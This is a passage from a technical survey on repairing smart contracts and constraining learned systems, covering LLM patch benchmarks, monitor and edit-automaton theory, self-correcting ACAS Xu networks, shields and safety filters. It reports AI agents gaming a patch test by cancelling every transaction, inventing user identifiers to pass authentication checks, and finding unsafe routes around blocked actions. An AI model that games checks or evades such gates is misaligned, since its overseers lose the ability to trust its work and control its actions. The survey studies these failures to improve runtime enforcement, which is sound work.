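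*Mitigating Error Propagation in Chain-of-Thought* studies the repair of 50 high-risk faults from audit competitions, many of which depend on the contract's purpose. For each fault, GPT-4o-mini proposes five repair strategies, scores them and keeps three. It writes three patches per strategy, keeps the best two from each set and merges the resulting six into one. The researchers compiled the final patch, had a second language model check it and reviewed it by hand. They judged 22 patches fully valid and 15 in need of small changes, while 11 had flaws in their core logic and two did not fix the fault at all. The model had found the officially recommended strategy in 31 cases, so even a correct plan did not always lead to a fully valid patch. Human reviewers can notice a wrong business rule, which Slither cannot, but the researchers did not run exploits against the patched contracts.

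*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a much harsher test. It collects 541 real attacks and selects 94 in which the contract was upgradeable, had public source code and had a record of legitimate use. One of the 541 attacks hit SafeMoon, a token whose `burn` function let anyone destroy anyone else's tokens, and earned the attacker $8.6 million. For each of the 94 cases, a language-model agent receives the contract, the type and location of the fault, and the attack, and writes a new version of the contract. The test program installs this version in a copy of the blockchain from the time of the attack, then replays the attack and legitimate transactions that call the same function. The attack must fail or yield less than 1% of the original profit, and the legitimate transactions must all succeed with unchanged behaviour.

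GPT-5.5 stopped 45 of the 94 attacks, but only 22 of its patches (23.4%) also preserved normal use. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 44, and 20 of its patches also preserved normal use. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 93, but only one of its patches did both. For the older GPT-5.2, the paper gives 24.5% in one place and 17.5% in another, so the best score is somewhat uncertain. The agents could run the test repeatedly for 30 minutes and keep their best attempt. An earlier version of the test checked only whether the attack failed, and agents learned to start the function with a command that cancels every transaction.

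These scores are likely out of date, since newer models are stronger. The gap between stopping an attack and preserving normal use is a more durable finding, because it comes from the patches themselves and a test that checked only for the fault would miss it.

The result probably differs from SolGPT's 74% because Huang and colleagues used contracts from live financial systems, where textbook faults seldom cause the losses. Reentrancy accounts for 9% of their 541 attacks. Accounting errors and price manipulation together account for 55%, and none of ContractFix's four templates addresses either.

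An attack can be replayed only after it has happened. Before deployment, somebody has to write the exploit, and agents can now do some of that work. In *PoCo*, Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues (2026) gave agents an auditor's description of each of 23 real vulnerabilities and asked for a working exploit. Across three models, the agents produced 50 exploits that ran, 32 of which demonstrated the right fault. Andersson and colleagues checked the exploits against the developers' own patches, which should block a correct exploit. A repair tool could easily use such exploits alongside its analysers. It would still need legitimate transactions to catch a patch like the one that always pays zero, and a person would have to read the patch to notice that the random numbers are still predictable.

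## When a guarantee can be carried over to a learned system

The evidence for a Solidity patch comes from an analysis of the contract's code. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model in the same way. Some repairs don't need this analysis, because their guarantee holds whatever the network computes.

### Three forms of guarantee

Write $\varphi(x, y)$ for the condition that output $y$ is allowed for input $x$. ContractFix's re-check aims at a guarantee about one artefact, a particular patched contract, for all its possible runs. The counterpart for a learned system concerns one network with fixed weights $w$:

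$$\text{for every input } x,\quad \varphi(x, f_w(x)).$$

To prove that a guarantee holds for a learned system, someone has to account for how billions of weights affect the output for every possible input. The proof no longer applies once anyone changes the weights.

Checking one output as it appears takes much less computation. A program receives $x$ and $y$, evaluates $\varphi(x, y)$ and passes or rejects the output. The result holds for that output only, and a rejection doesn't give the operator a replacement.

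A third form of guarantee concerns the repair step. Suppose an engineer writes a function $R$ that takes the input and the model's proposed output and returns the output that will take effect. The engineer then proves, once, that

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ and every possible output } y,\quad \varphi(x, R(x, y)).$$

For any model $f$ the operator installs, $f(x)$ is one of the possible values of $y$, so $R(x, f(x))$ satisfies the condition for every input $x$.

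For example, a shop uses a language model to propose refunds, and no refund may be negative or exceed the price paid, $p(x)$. The repair step is $R(x, y) = \min(\max(y, 0),\, p(x))$. Whatever number $y$ is, the result lies between 0 and $p(x)$, so the proof takes one line and never mentions the weights. It still holds if the shop changes models, or if someone has trained the model to steal. (If the model's output isn't a number, $R$ has to handle that too, perhaps by returning zero.)

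Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, study guarantees of this form for ordinary programs. Their rewriter takes any program and returns one that satisfies the policy. If the original already satisfied it, the new program must behave equivalently. One example policy forbids untrusted programs from reacting to the existence of a secret file. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour depends on the file. But a rewriter can enforce the policy without deciding this, by changing each program so that directory listings omit the file.

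ContractFix has no proof that its templates work for every contract, so it re-checks each patched contract separately. *Tether* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring agents, comes closer to the third form. It proves that seven safety conditions hold throughout every finite sequence of actions that a certain policy allows, from every initial state. The proof, checked in the proof language Lean, concerns the policy and not the model that proposes the actions.

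### The premises of the argument

A proof about $R$ is only part of the argument that a repaired system is safe to use. The whole argument has six premises:

1. A program can decide whether an output satisfies the condition.
2. The checker has access to everything that settles the question.
3. For every violation, the repair step can find an allowed output and put it in place in time.
4. The repaired system is still useful.
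5. Nothing that the model does can take effect without passing the checker.
6. An output that satisfies the condition doesn't cause the harm that people were worried about.

### Conditions that a program can decide

Hamlen and colleagues show that static analysis can enforce exactly those policies that an algorithm can decide for every program. "Stops within 100 steps" is one such policy, because a program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and the analyser can test every combination of those symbols. No algorithm can decide "stops eventually" for every program. An analyser can still prevent violations by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it then rejects many programs that stop later.

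Securify's rule against writes after an external call is a substitute of the same kind. Solidity therefore meets the premise for the substitute condition, but checking this condition produces false alarms.

For a learned system, checking one output is often easier than checking a whole program. Comparing a refund with a price is trivial, but conditions about meaning are harder to check. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. One rule caps the total it may transfer to any one recipient per day, and a program can enforce this exactly with a counter for each recipient and day. Another rule forbids sending emails that contain personal data to recipients not on an approved list. Only a fallible judge, such as another model, can decide whether a text contains personal data.

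A fallible judge allows at most a statistical guarantee. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions. For any given miss rate, there is a lowest achievable rate of wrongful blocks, and no combination of judges that use the same information can do better. An operator can also bound the miss rate by using a sample of known violations to set the judge's threshold. This works only if later violations resemble the sample, and an attacker can prevent that by rewording the email. If the judge is poor enough, the only threshold that meets the bound may be one that blocks every email.

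### What the checker has access to

A better algorithm doesn't help if the checker lacks the relevant facts. This is a fairly small problem for contracts, because the analyser has all the contract's code. It has no information about the other contracts that will call this one, but the reordered `refund` function is safe against any of them. Transaction order is an exception, since the code doesn't determine it.

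With learned systems, the missing fact is often what we need to verify. If a language model says a drug is safe in pregnancy, the question and answer alone don't show whether that is true. The agent that deleted a file from the build cache is an easier case, because access records would have supplied the missing fact.

A checker that works at run time also has no access to the future. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can only halt the program before a bad one. The answer is that it can enforce nothing beyond safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Let $\sigma$ be a run, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be its first $i$ steps. A set $P$ of allowed runs is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation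 $\tau$ can put right:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P.$$

"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, because the first forbidden message breaks the rule permanently. Schneider describes the monitor as a security automaton, a machine with states and rules for moving between them. This policy needs two states. The automaton starts in "no file read", which allows every step. Reading a file moves it to "file read", which allows every step except sending. The automaton runs alongside the program and halts it before any step the current state doesn't allow.

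A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property, so a monitor can never detect a moment when the program has failed. In Schneider's example, a customer pays a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer, but it can't guarantee the service, because the seller may stop. Adding a deadline, such as "serve within ten steps of payment", helps because the property can then fail at a definite moment.

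### Two loan decisions

Other conditions depend on more than one run of the system. Suppose a bank requires that two applicants whose applications differ only in sex receive the same decision. Its model refuses a woman with an income of 40,000 and debts of 5,000, then approves a man with the same figures. Together these decisions violate the requirement, but neither shows a violation by itself, because the model might have given the other applicant the same decision. A checker that receives one decision at a time therefore has to pass both.

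*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the theory for such conditions. An ordinary property $P$ is a set of allowed runs, and a system whose set of runs is $T$ satisfies it if $T \subseteq P$. A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of allowed systems, each represented by the set of all its runs, and the system satisfies it if $T \in H$. Every ordinary property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property.

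The bank's rule is a case of hypersafety, which means that a finite number of finite runs is enough to prove a violation. If $k$ runs are always enough, the condition is called $k$-safety, so the bank's rule is 2-safety. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a $k$-safety condition on one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies running side by side. For the bank, this suggests running the model twice. Let $\bar{x}$ be application $x$ with the sex changed, and approve the loan if the model approves either version:

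$$R_f(x) = f(x) \text{ or } f(\bar{x}).$$

Swapping $x$ and $\bar{x}$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so both applicants get the same decision. This holds for every model that always gives the same answer to the same input, and proving it again requires no analysis of the weights. But the repair step needs more access than before, because it has to call the model a second time. The bank could also delete the applicant's sex before the model receives the application, much as the rewriter hides the secret file.

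Neither method works for a condition that no finite set of runs can refute. Clarkson and Schneider's example is the requirement that the mean response time over all of a system's runs be at most one second. No finite number of recorded slow responses can refute it, because enough quick ones in other runs could still bring the mean down.

Blocking outputs can make a system violate a hyperproperty, though it cannot make one violate a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If a filter removes every run except those that output the secret bit, the remaining output reveals the secret.

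Static analysis is less restricted here, because a tool such as HoRStify can analyse all of a contract's runs together. For a large network, a repair step like the bank's has to take the place of that analysis.

### Putting an allowed output in place

A Solidity patch can nearly always fall back safely by cancelling the transaction. Blocking an agent's next action is a similar fallback, because if the actions so far satisfy a safety property, they still satisfy it when the next one is blocked. But this only works before the agent acts, since nobody can undo an email it has already sent. Some systems have no neutral output at all. For example, a steering controller always has to set the wheels at some angle.

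Halting the program is also a rather blunt response, so *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor of the program's actions. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, and an insertion automaton can add actions or halt. An edit automaton can do all of this. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the property, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the property.

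Suppose the shop's agent can now pay refunds itself, and every refund must be followed by a log entry. When the agent proposes a refund to customer A, a monitor that can only halt has no good choice. If it lets the refund through, the agent may stop without writing the entry. If it halts the agent, it may spoil a run in which the entry was about to come. An edit automaton can hold the refund back until it can emit both:

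| The agent proposes | The monitor emits | The monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Refund A | Nothing | Refund A |
| Log entry A | Refund A, log entry A | Nothing |
| Refund B | Nothing | Refund B |
| Nothing more | Nothing | Refund B |

Customer A gets the money and the log is correct. Customer B gets nothing, but the shop has no unrecorded refund. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs by holding back actions until the sequence so far is valid and then releasing them, provided a program can decide the property. For runs that never end, edit automata can enforce safety properties, some liveness properties and what *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) calls infinite renewal properties, where a valid run returns to a valid state again and again.

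The method fails if the agent needs the result of the refund before it can continue. For example, if the log entry has to include a payment reference, the monitor waits for the entry while the agent waits for the reference, and neither can proceed. For interactive programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, under which the monitor must allow each action of a valid run before it considers the next. Under this definition, all four kinds of automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions. Ray proves a similar limit for agents. A gate that must decide before each irreversible action cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", even with a perfect judge.

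The shop has two options. It can change the rule to "no refund without an earlier log entry", which is a safety property, so the monitor only has to block refunds that have no entry. The log may then contain refunds that never happened, but an accountant can correct those. Alternatively, the monitor can write the entry itself after each refund and drop the agent's duplicate. It can do this because it has the customer's name, the amount and the payment reference, but it could not if the entry needed a password that only the agent had.

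Even then, the logging service could fail just after the payment. In a smart contract, a single transaction could make the payment and record it, and cancel both if either failed. The shop's bank and its log don't share such a mechanism.

### Corrections to the theory

Later work has narrowed these results. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried, as an exercise, to prove that Ligatti and colleagues' example of an edit automaton enforces its stated policy. They could not, because the example's automaton differs from the one the theorem constructs. The example's policy is that customers must pay for the apples they take. Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses without paying, then pays for two apples and takes them. The example's automaton issues a warning about the first apple and lets the later purchase through. The theorem's automaton emits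 nothing, because it releases only the longest valid beginning of a run.

The same thing could happen in the shop. If the agent never logs A's refund but logs B's correctly, the theorem's monitor holds both refunds indefinitely. A monitor that tracks each refund separately would pay B. Both monitors are sound, and both are transparent as long as the order of unrelated refunds doesn't matter. The designer has to decide what happens to the good parts of a bad run, because soundness and transparency don't settle it.

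Hamlen and colleagues corrected Schneider's result by showing that his class of enforceable policies is only an upper bound. For example, a monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce a rule against halting. This limit matters in practice because an agent that a monitor stops halfway through moving a customer's records could leave them split between two databases.

A monitor also detects some violations too late to prevent them. Hamlen and colleagues describe a program that announces that it has finished with a resource and later uses it again. The monitor detects the false announcement only when the program uses the resource again, and by then another program may already have it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict whether the program will ever use the resource again, which no algorithm can do for every program.

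Schneider had already pointed out that a monitor can't enforce a limit on waiting time in seconds, because it can halt a program but can't stop time from passing. Basin (2012) and others refined the theory by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's monitor can only observe incoming emails and the actions of other users.

### Keeping the system useful

Ligatti and colleagues note that, without transparency, a monitor can enforce any property by ignoring the program and always producing the same acceptable output. The shop could set every refund to zero and still have a valid proof. The language-model agents that "repaired" contracts by cancelling every transaction used the same loophole.

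To rule this out for a learned system, the engineer can also prove that $R(x, y) = y$ whenever $\varphi(x, y)$ holds. The refund formula meets this condition because it leaves any amount between zero and the price unchanged. Solidity tools have no comparable proof and rely on tests and replayed transactions. But the proof for the learned system doesn't cover outputs that the repair step changes. If the model proposes a refund of 500 on a purchase of 50, the formula reduces it to 50, although the shop may have owed the customer only 20.

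Blocking one of an agent's actions also affects what it tries next. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes measurements on τ-Bench, a test of tool-using agents. Models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after the checker had blocked the direct one. Ray shows that an agent's error rate without a gate does not necessarily predict its error rate with one.

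*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a gate with fixed rules could raise an agent's success rate as well as its safety. The gate blocked forbidden actions that would have silently damaged the stored data and made the task impossible to complete. Tests of whether a repaired agent is still useful should therefore be run with the repair switched on.

### Ways around the checker

Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Satisfying the first assumption takes more work than it seems to. To enforce "send no message after reading a file", somebody has to identify every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones.

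A Solidity patch is part of the contract, so everyone who calls that address runs the patched code. The patch can still be bypassed if a lock covers `withdraw` but not `transfer`, or if the contract sits behind a proxy whose owner can replace the logic.

An output repair is separate from the network, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Weight repair is better in this respect because copying the weights also copies the repair, at least until someone trains the model further. With agents, a single tool can also offer many ways to produce the same effect, so a rule that guards the delete command doesn't stop an agent from writing a short script that overwrites the file.

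### Whether the condition captures the harm

A proof about $R$ cannot establish that $\varphi$ is the right condition. The condition matches the harm closely for reentrancy, but it matched poorly for bad randomness, because patches could pass the tests and still leave the numbers predictable.

An agent could satisfy all of the shop's exact conditions and still refund the full price to someone who never returned the goods. It could also log a false reason after each refund. Ray therefore uses "certified" only relative to the stated conditions or to explicit statistical assumptions, not to mean that the agent's behaviour is safe in general.

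Longer policies are harder to get right. The policy *Tether* tests has 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exemptions, and the paper warns that errors easily enter such policies. It therefore proves seven simpler conditions about the policy, using a language model to look for a proof or a counterexample. A person can read seven conditions more carefully than 24 rules with exemptions, but still has to judge whether they are the right ones.

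Schneider recommends building a policy from small rules, each with its own automaton. Monitors that can only halt a program can run together and enforce all of their rules. The shop could therefore add a rule that the agent can pay a refund only after the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. That would stop the refund for goods that never came back, provided the warehouse's records are accurate and the checker can read them.

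## Correcting the outputs of classifiers and controllers

The closest counterpart to a Solidity repair tool is an extra layer at the end of a trained classifier. It checks each output against a list of rules and rearranges the scores if the output breaks one. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) calls the classifier with this layer a self-correcting network.

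Their main test case is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Engineers first worked out the best advice for every situation and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. That is too large for many unmanned aircraft, so they trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and produces one score for each of five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Which network is used depends on the previous advice and on how soon the aircraft will lose their vertical separation. Other researchers have used the same networks to test weight repair.

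A network that approximates the table can introduce errors that the table did not have. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore set out ten rules for the networks and wrote a program to prove or refute each one. One rule is that "clear of conflict" must not be the top choice when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

### Rules about the order of the scores

Leino and colleagues handle rules of a particular form, which they call safe-ordering constraints. Each is a pair $\langle P, Q \rangle$. The precondition $P$ is any condition on the input that a program can decide. The postcondition $Q$ combines comparisons of the form $y_i < y_j$ between scores, using "and" and "or". A network $f$ satisfies the constraint at input $x$ if

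$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

For the rule about an approaching intruder, $P$ requires a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an intruder almost dead ahead and flying the opposite way, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. If $y_0$ is the score for "clear of conflict", $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the scores for the four turns and the highest score wins, then $Q$ is

$$y_0 < y_i \quad \text{for at least one } i \in \{1, 2, 3, 4\}.$$

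(The original ACAS Xu networks give the best option the lowest score. Leino and colleagues reverse this.)

Nine of the ten rules constrain only the order of the scores. The tenth limits the score itself, and Leino and colleagues leave it out because the exact values mean little in a classifier. Restricting the rules to order also makes the repair easy, since a program can produce any order by rearranging the existing scores.

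### The correction step by step

The correction layer receives the input $x$ and the network's scores $y$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Check the scores against every rule. If they satisfy all of them, return them unchanged.
2. Otherwise, collect the postconditions of all rules whose preconditions hold for $x$. Rewrite them as a list of alternatives, each of which is a plain set of comparisons.
3. Move the alternatives that let the current top choice stay on top to the front of the list.
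4. Take the first alternative that doesn't contradict itself. To test this, draw an arrow from option $i$ to option $j$ for every comparison $y_j < y_i$. The comparisons are compatible exactly if the arrows form no loop.
5. Rank the options so that every arrow points down the ranking, with the current top choice first if possible. Give the highest score to the first option, the second highest to the next, and so on.

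If every alternative contains a loop, the layer abstains and returns no scores.

Leino and colleagues give an example using another ACAS Xu rule. When the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. In the example, the network's scores are [100, 900, 300, 140, 500], which break the rule. The layer can satisfy the rule by placing "clear of conflict" above any one of the turns, and it picks weak right.

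| Option | Score before | New rank | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 4 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 5 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 2 | 500 |

The result is [300, 900, 140, 100, 500], and the advice is still a weak left turn. Swapping the scores of "clear of conflict" and "strong left" would have been a smaller change. The algorithm preserves the top choice but doesn't always find the smallest change.

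### Safety and transparency

Leino and colleagues prove two main theorems. By the safety theorem, the corrected scores satisfy the rules at $x$ whenever any scores could. The theorem holds for every network because it is a guarantee about the repair step. It requires that a program can decide the preconditions and that no two scores are equal.

The layer abstains only where the rules contradict each other. For example, one rule might require $y_0 < y_1$ for $x \le 0.5$ and another $y_1 < y_0$ for $x \ge 0.5$, which leaves no valid output at $x = 0.5$. An unmanned aircraft can't stop and report an error, so its engineers need to rule out such contradictions before it flies. The rules for each ACAS Xu network are compatible at every input.

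By the transparency theorem, the layer keeps the network's top choice whenever some permitted order has that choice on top. This is a stronger requirement than leaving valid outputs alone, because it also limits how the layer can change invalid ones. So if the rules always permit the correct answer, the correction never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

Both theorems cover a single evaluation of the network, but because its sensors are imprecise, ACAS Xu evaluates the network for several states the aircraft might be in and averages the scores, weighted by how likely each state is. The average can break a rule that every individual evaluation satisfies. Suppose an intruder is approaching head-on and two states are equally likely. "Clear of conflict" scores 500 in both states, weak left scores 600 in the first, weak right scores 600 in the second, and all other scores are 0. "Clear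 of conflict" is not the top score in either state, but it averages 500 while each weak turn averages 300, so the system would advise no turn. To prevent this, an engineer would have to apply the correction to the averages as well.

### Results on the benchmarks

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 were known to break at least one rule. Leino and colleagues made all 36 safe, and the corrected networks scored 100% on the test data. They compare this with ART, a training method that adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour and tries to reduce that penalty to zero. ART also made all 36 networks safe, but their average accuracy was 94.4%.

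The original training data are not public, so each network is tested on 5,000 random inputs, with the original network's own answers as labels. The original networks score 100% by construction, and a corrected network also scores 100% if the correction never changes the top choice on a test input. A corrected network's 100% score is good evidence that the correction preserved the original behaviour, but it doesn't show that the advice was right.

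One rule, for example, applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was weak left, and it permits only "clear of conflict" or another weak left. Katz and colleagues found an input for which a network breaks this rule and disagrees with the original table. A correction there has to change the network's top choice, and the test would count that change as an error even if it restored the table's advice. The test inputs included no such case.

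"Unsafe" is also a strong word for most of these networks. Thirty-five of the 36 break the rule from the worked example, that "clear of conflict" must not score lowest when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

The correction works even if nobody has found the fault. Katz and colleagues' program ran out of time while checking one network against a rule that forbids strong turns at large vertical separation, so that network remained among the nine that Leino and colleagues counted as already safe. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports an input for which the network breaks the rule. The self-correcting version satisfies the rule anyway. ContractFix, by contrast, patches only the faults that its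 analysers have reported.

Leino and colleagues also corrected a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It had to satisfy 500 rules, each requiring the same answer throughout a small region around one input. The original network satisfied 328 rules and was 99.9% accurate. The ART version satisfied 481, but its accuracy fell to 96.8%. The self-correcting version satisfied all 500 and stayed at 99.9%.

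The correction added 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu and 0.82 milliseconds for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 24 million weights. The delay depends mainly on the number of options and hardly on the size of the network. Because the ACAS Xu networks are small, the correction made them take up to eight times as long to answer. Leino and colleagues measured these times on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor, and an aircraft's hardware would probably be slower.

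In the ResNet-50 test, the 100 image classes were divided into 20 groups of five, and the rule required the five highest-scoring classes to come from the same group. Without the correction, the network broke this rule on about 98% of images. The correction removed every violation without changing the top choice. But if the top choice comes from the wrong group, the correction fills the next four places with the rest of that group, which pushes the right answer out of the top five.

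### A near-collision that breaks no rule

The ACAS Xu rules apply to single outputs, but a collision results from a long series of them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to search for flights that lead to them. They favoured the system by assuming that its sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice instantly and the intruder flies in a straight line. The search still usually took less than a minute to find a flight that ended with the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

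In one of these flights, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The slower aircraft flies at 114 feet per second at the same altitude, about 61,500 feet away, and is already clear of the intruder's path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if neither turned. After seven seconds, the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns, which bring the slower aircraft into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later the two are about 250 feet apart.

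None of the ten rules applies at any point in this flight. Four of them cover only aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more, and each of the other six covers one network in narrow circumstances. One requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, but only if the intruder is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Every output therefore meets the constraints, and a self-correcting network would return all of these scores unchanged even though the manoeuvre is wrong.

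It would be hard to add an ordering rule for this case, because whether a weak right turn is wrong depends on where both aircraft will be a minute later. Julian and Kochenderfer point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) that a proof of safety must include how the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran changed the system slightly, by rounding the networks' inputs to a grid, and proved in this way that it was safe for part of the speed range, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about half an hour of computing.

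### Shields

A shield classifies an action as safe or unsafe by what could happen afterwards. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed shields for agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) recommends shields for trained networks when retraining costs too much or the network belongs to someone else.

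Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

The shield forbids the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve could close again. A check that considered only the present level would let the agent open it at 95 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away once the valve has closed.

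To compute such limits, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. The environment may do anything that a model of it allows. Let $W$ be the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. If the game is in state $g$ and the shield observes $l$, it permits action $a$ exactly when the next state $\delta(g, l, a)$ is in $W$:

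$$a \text{ is permitted} \iff \delta(g, l, a) \in W.$$

Every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action, so the shield never has to abstain. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent cannot break the rules as long as the model is right. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could turn it into a violation.

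The proof depends on the model of the environment. If the environment does something the model excludes, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the shield no longer offers any protection. Suppose the pipe delivers 3 litres per second instead of 2. Opening the valve at 93 litres can then add 9 litres before it closes, and the tank overflows even though the shield worked as designed.

Shielding works well when the model is right. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block. With a shield, the car never crashed and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. They call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

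Much recent work tries to weaken this requirement. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that uses sampled data to estimate a range for each transition probability and assumes the worst case within those ranges. Its guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, point out that shields without a complete model typically look only one or a few steps ahead. Their shield learns to estimate the probability that a longer series of actions will finish safely. This made training considerably safer, but its estimates can contain errors that a solved game would not.

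### Safety filters and the wet road

Cars and drones have continuous controls, so engineers usually give them a safety filter, which makes the smallest change to the proposed control input that keeps the system safe. Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is zero or more in every safe state $x$, let $\hat f(x, u)$ be the state that a model predicts after input $u$, and let $u_{\text{nom}}$ be the controller's proposal. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) defines the filter's output as the input that solves

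$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\hat f(x,u)) - c \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h(x).$$

Here $c \ge 0$ is an allowance for errors in the model, and $0 < \gamma \le 1$. The margin can shrink by at most the fraction $\gamma$ in each step, so it never falls below zero if $c$ is large enough to cover the model's errors. The filter does not change a proposal that already satisfies the condition, so it is transparent in the same sense as a monitor that leaves valid actions alone.

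For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ and speed $v$, a natural choice is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the strongest braking the car can manage. The fraction is the distance the car needs to stop. At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², it is $400/16 = 25$ metres. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the margin is 5 metres, and the filter can safely let the car continue for a moment.

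On a wet road the same car may brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs $400/8 = 50$ metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{400 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 30} \approx 12.6$ m/s, or about 45 km/h. The dry-road guarantee no longer holds, although the filter's software has no fault.

An engineer could assume a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² from the start. The filter would then be safe on both surfaces, though it would still fail on ice. On a dry road, 30 metres from an obstacle, it would limit the car to 15.5 m/s when 21.9 m/s is safe. Proofs about neural controllers also depend on the assumed braking limit. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to prove that a network will never drive into the car in front, however long the trip, but they assume a fixed maximum braking force.

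A filter based on a wrong model can often fail to keep a system safe. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested filters on a simulated race car. With a filter based on a simpler vehicle model that did not match the car's behaviour, 29 to 35% of episodes were unsafe. Their own filter learns the vehicle's behaviour from data and treats a state as safe only if some emergency manoeuvre within the steering and motor limits would still avoid the obstacle. On 200 new layouts, the route planner was unsafe on 12 without this filter and on none with it, and it completed the task just as often. The filter also kept its advantage when the tyres' friction differed greatly from what it had learned.

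This is encouraging, but zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The filter also treats only the steering and motor limits as absolute. It may relax the collision condition when it would otherwise find no solution, so its proof doesn't rule out collisions.

### What a filter costs

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, built a filter for a simulated drone that flies through narrow mazes. At each moment, the filter computes an ellipse of accelerations that keep the drone clear of the walls. If the network outputs an acceleration outside the ellipse, the filter moves it inside. In one flight, the network's output would have kept the drone accelerating towards a bend. The filter made the drone brake instead, and it took the turn and reached its goal. With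 the same weights and no filter, the drone hit the far wall.

In another test, an untrained network hit a wall on every flight without the filter, and with the filter it never hit a wall but never reached the goal either. The filter's guarantee held even though the network could not fly at all, so it is no evidence that the drone is useful.

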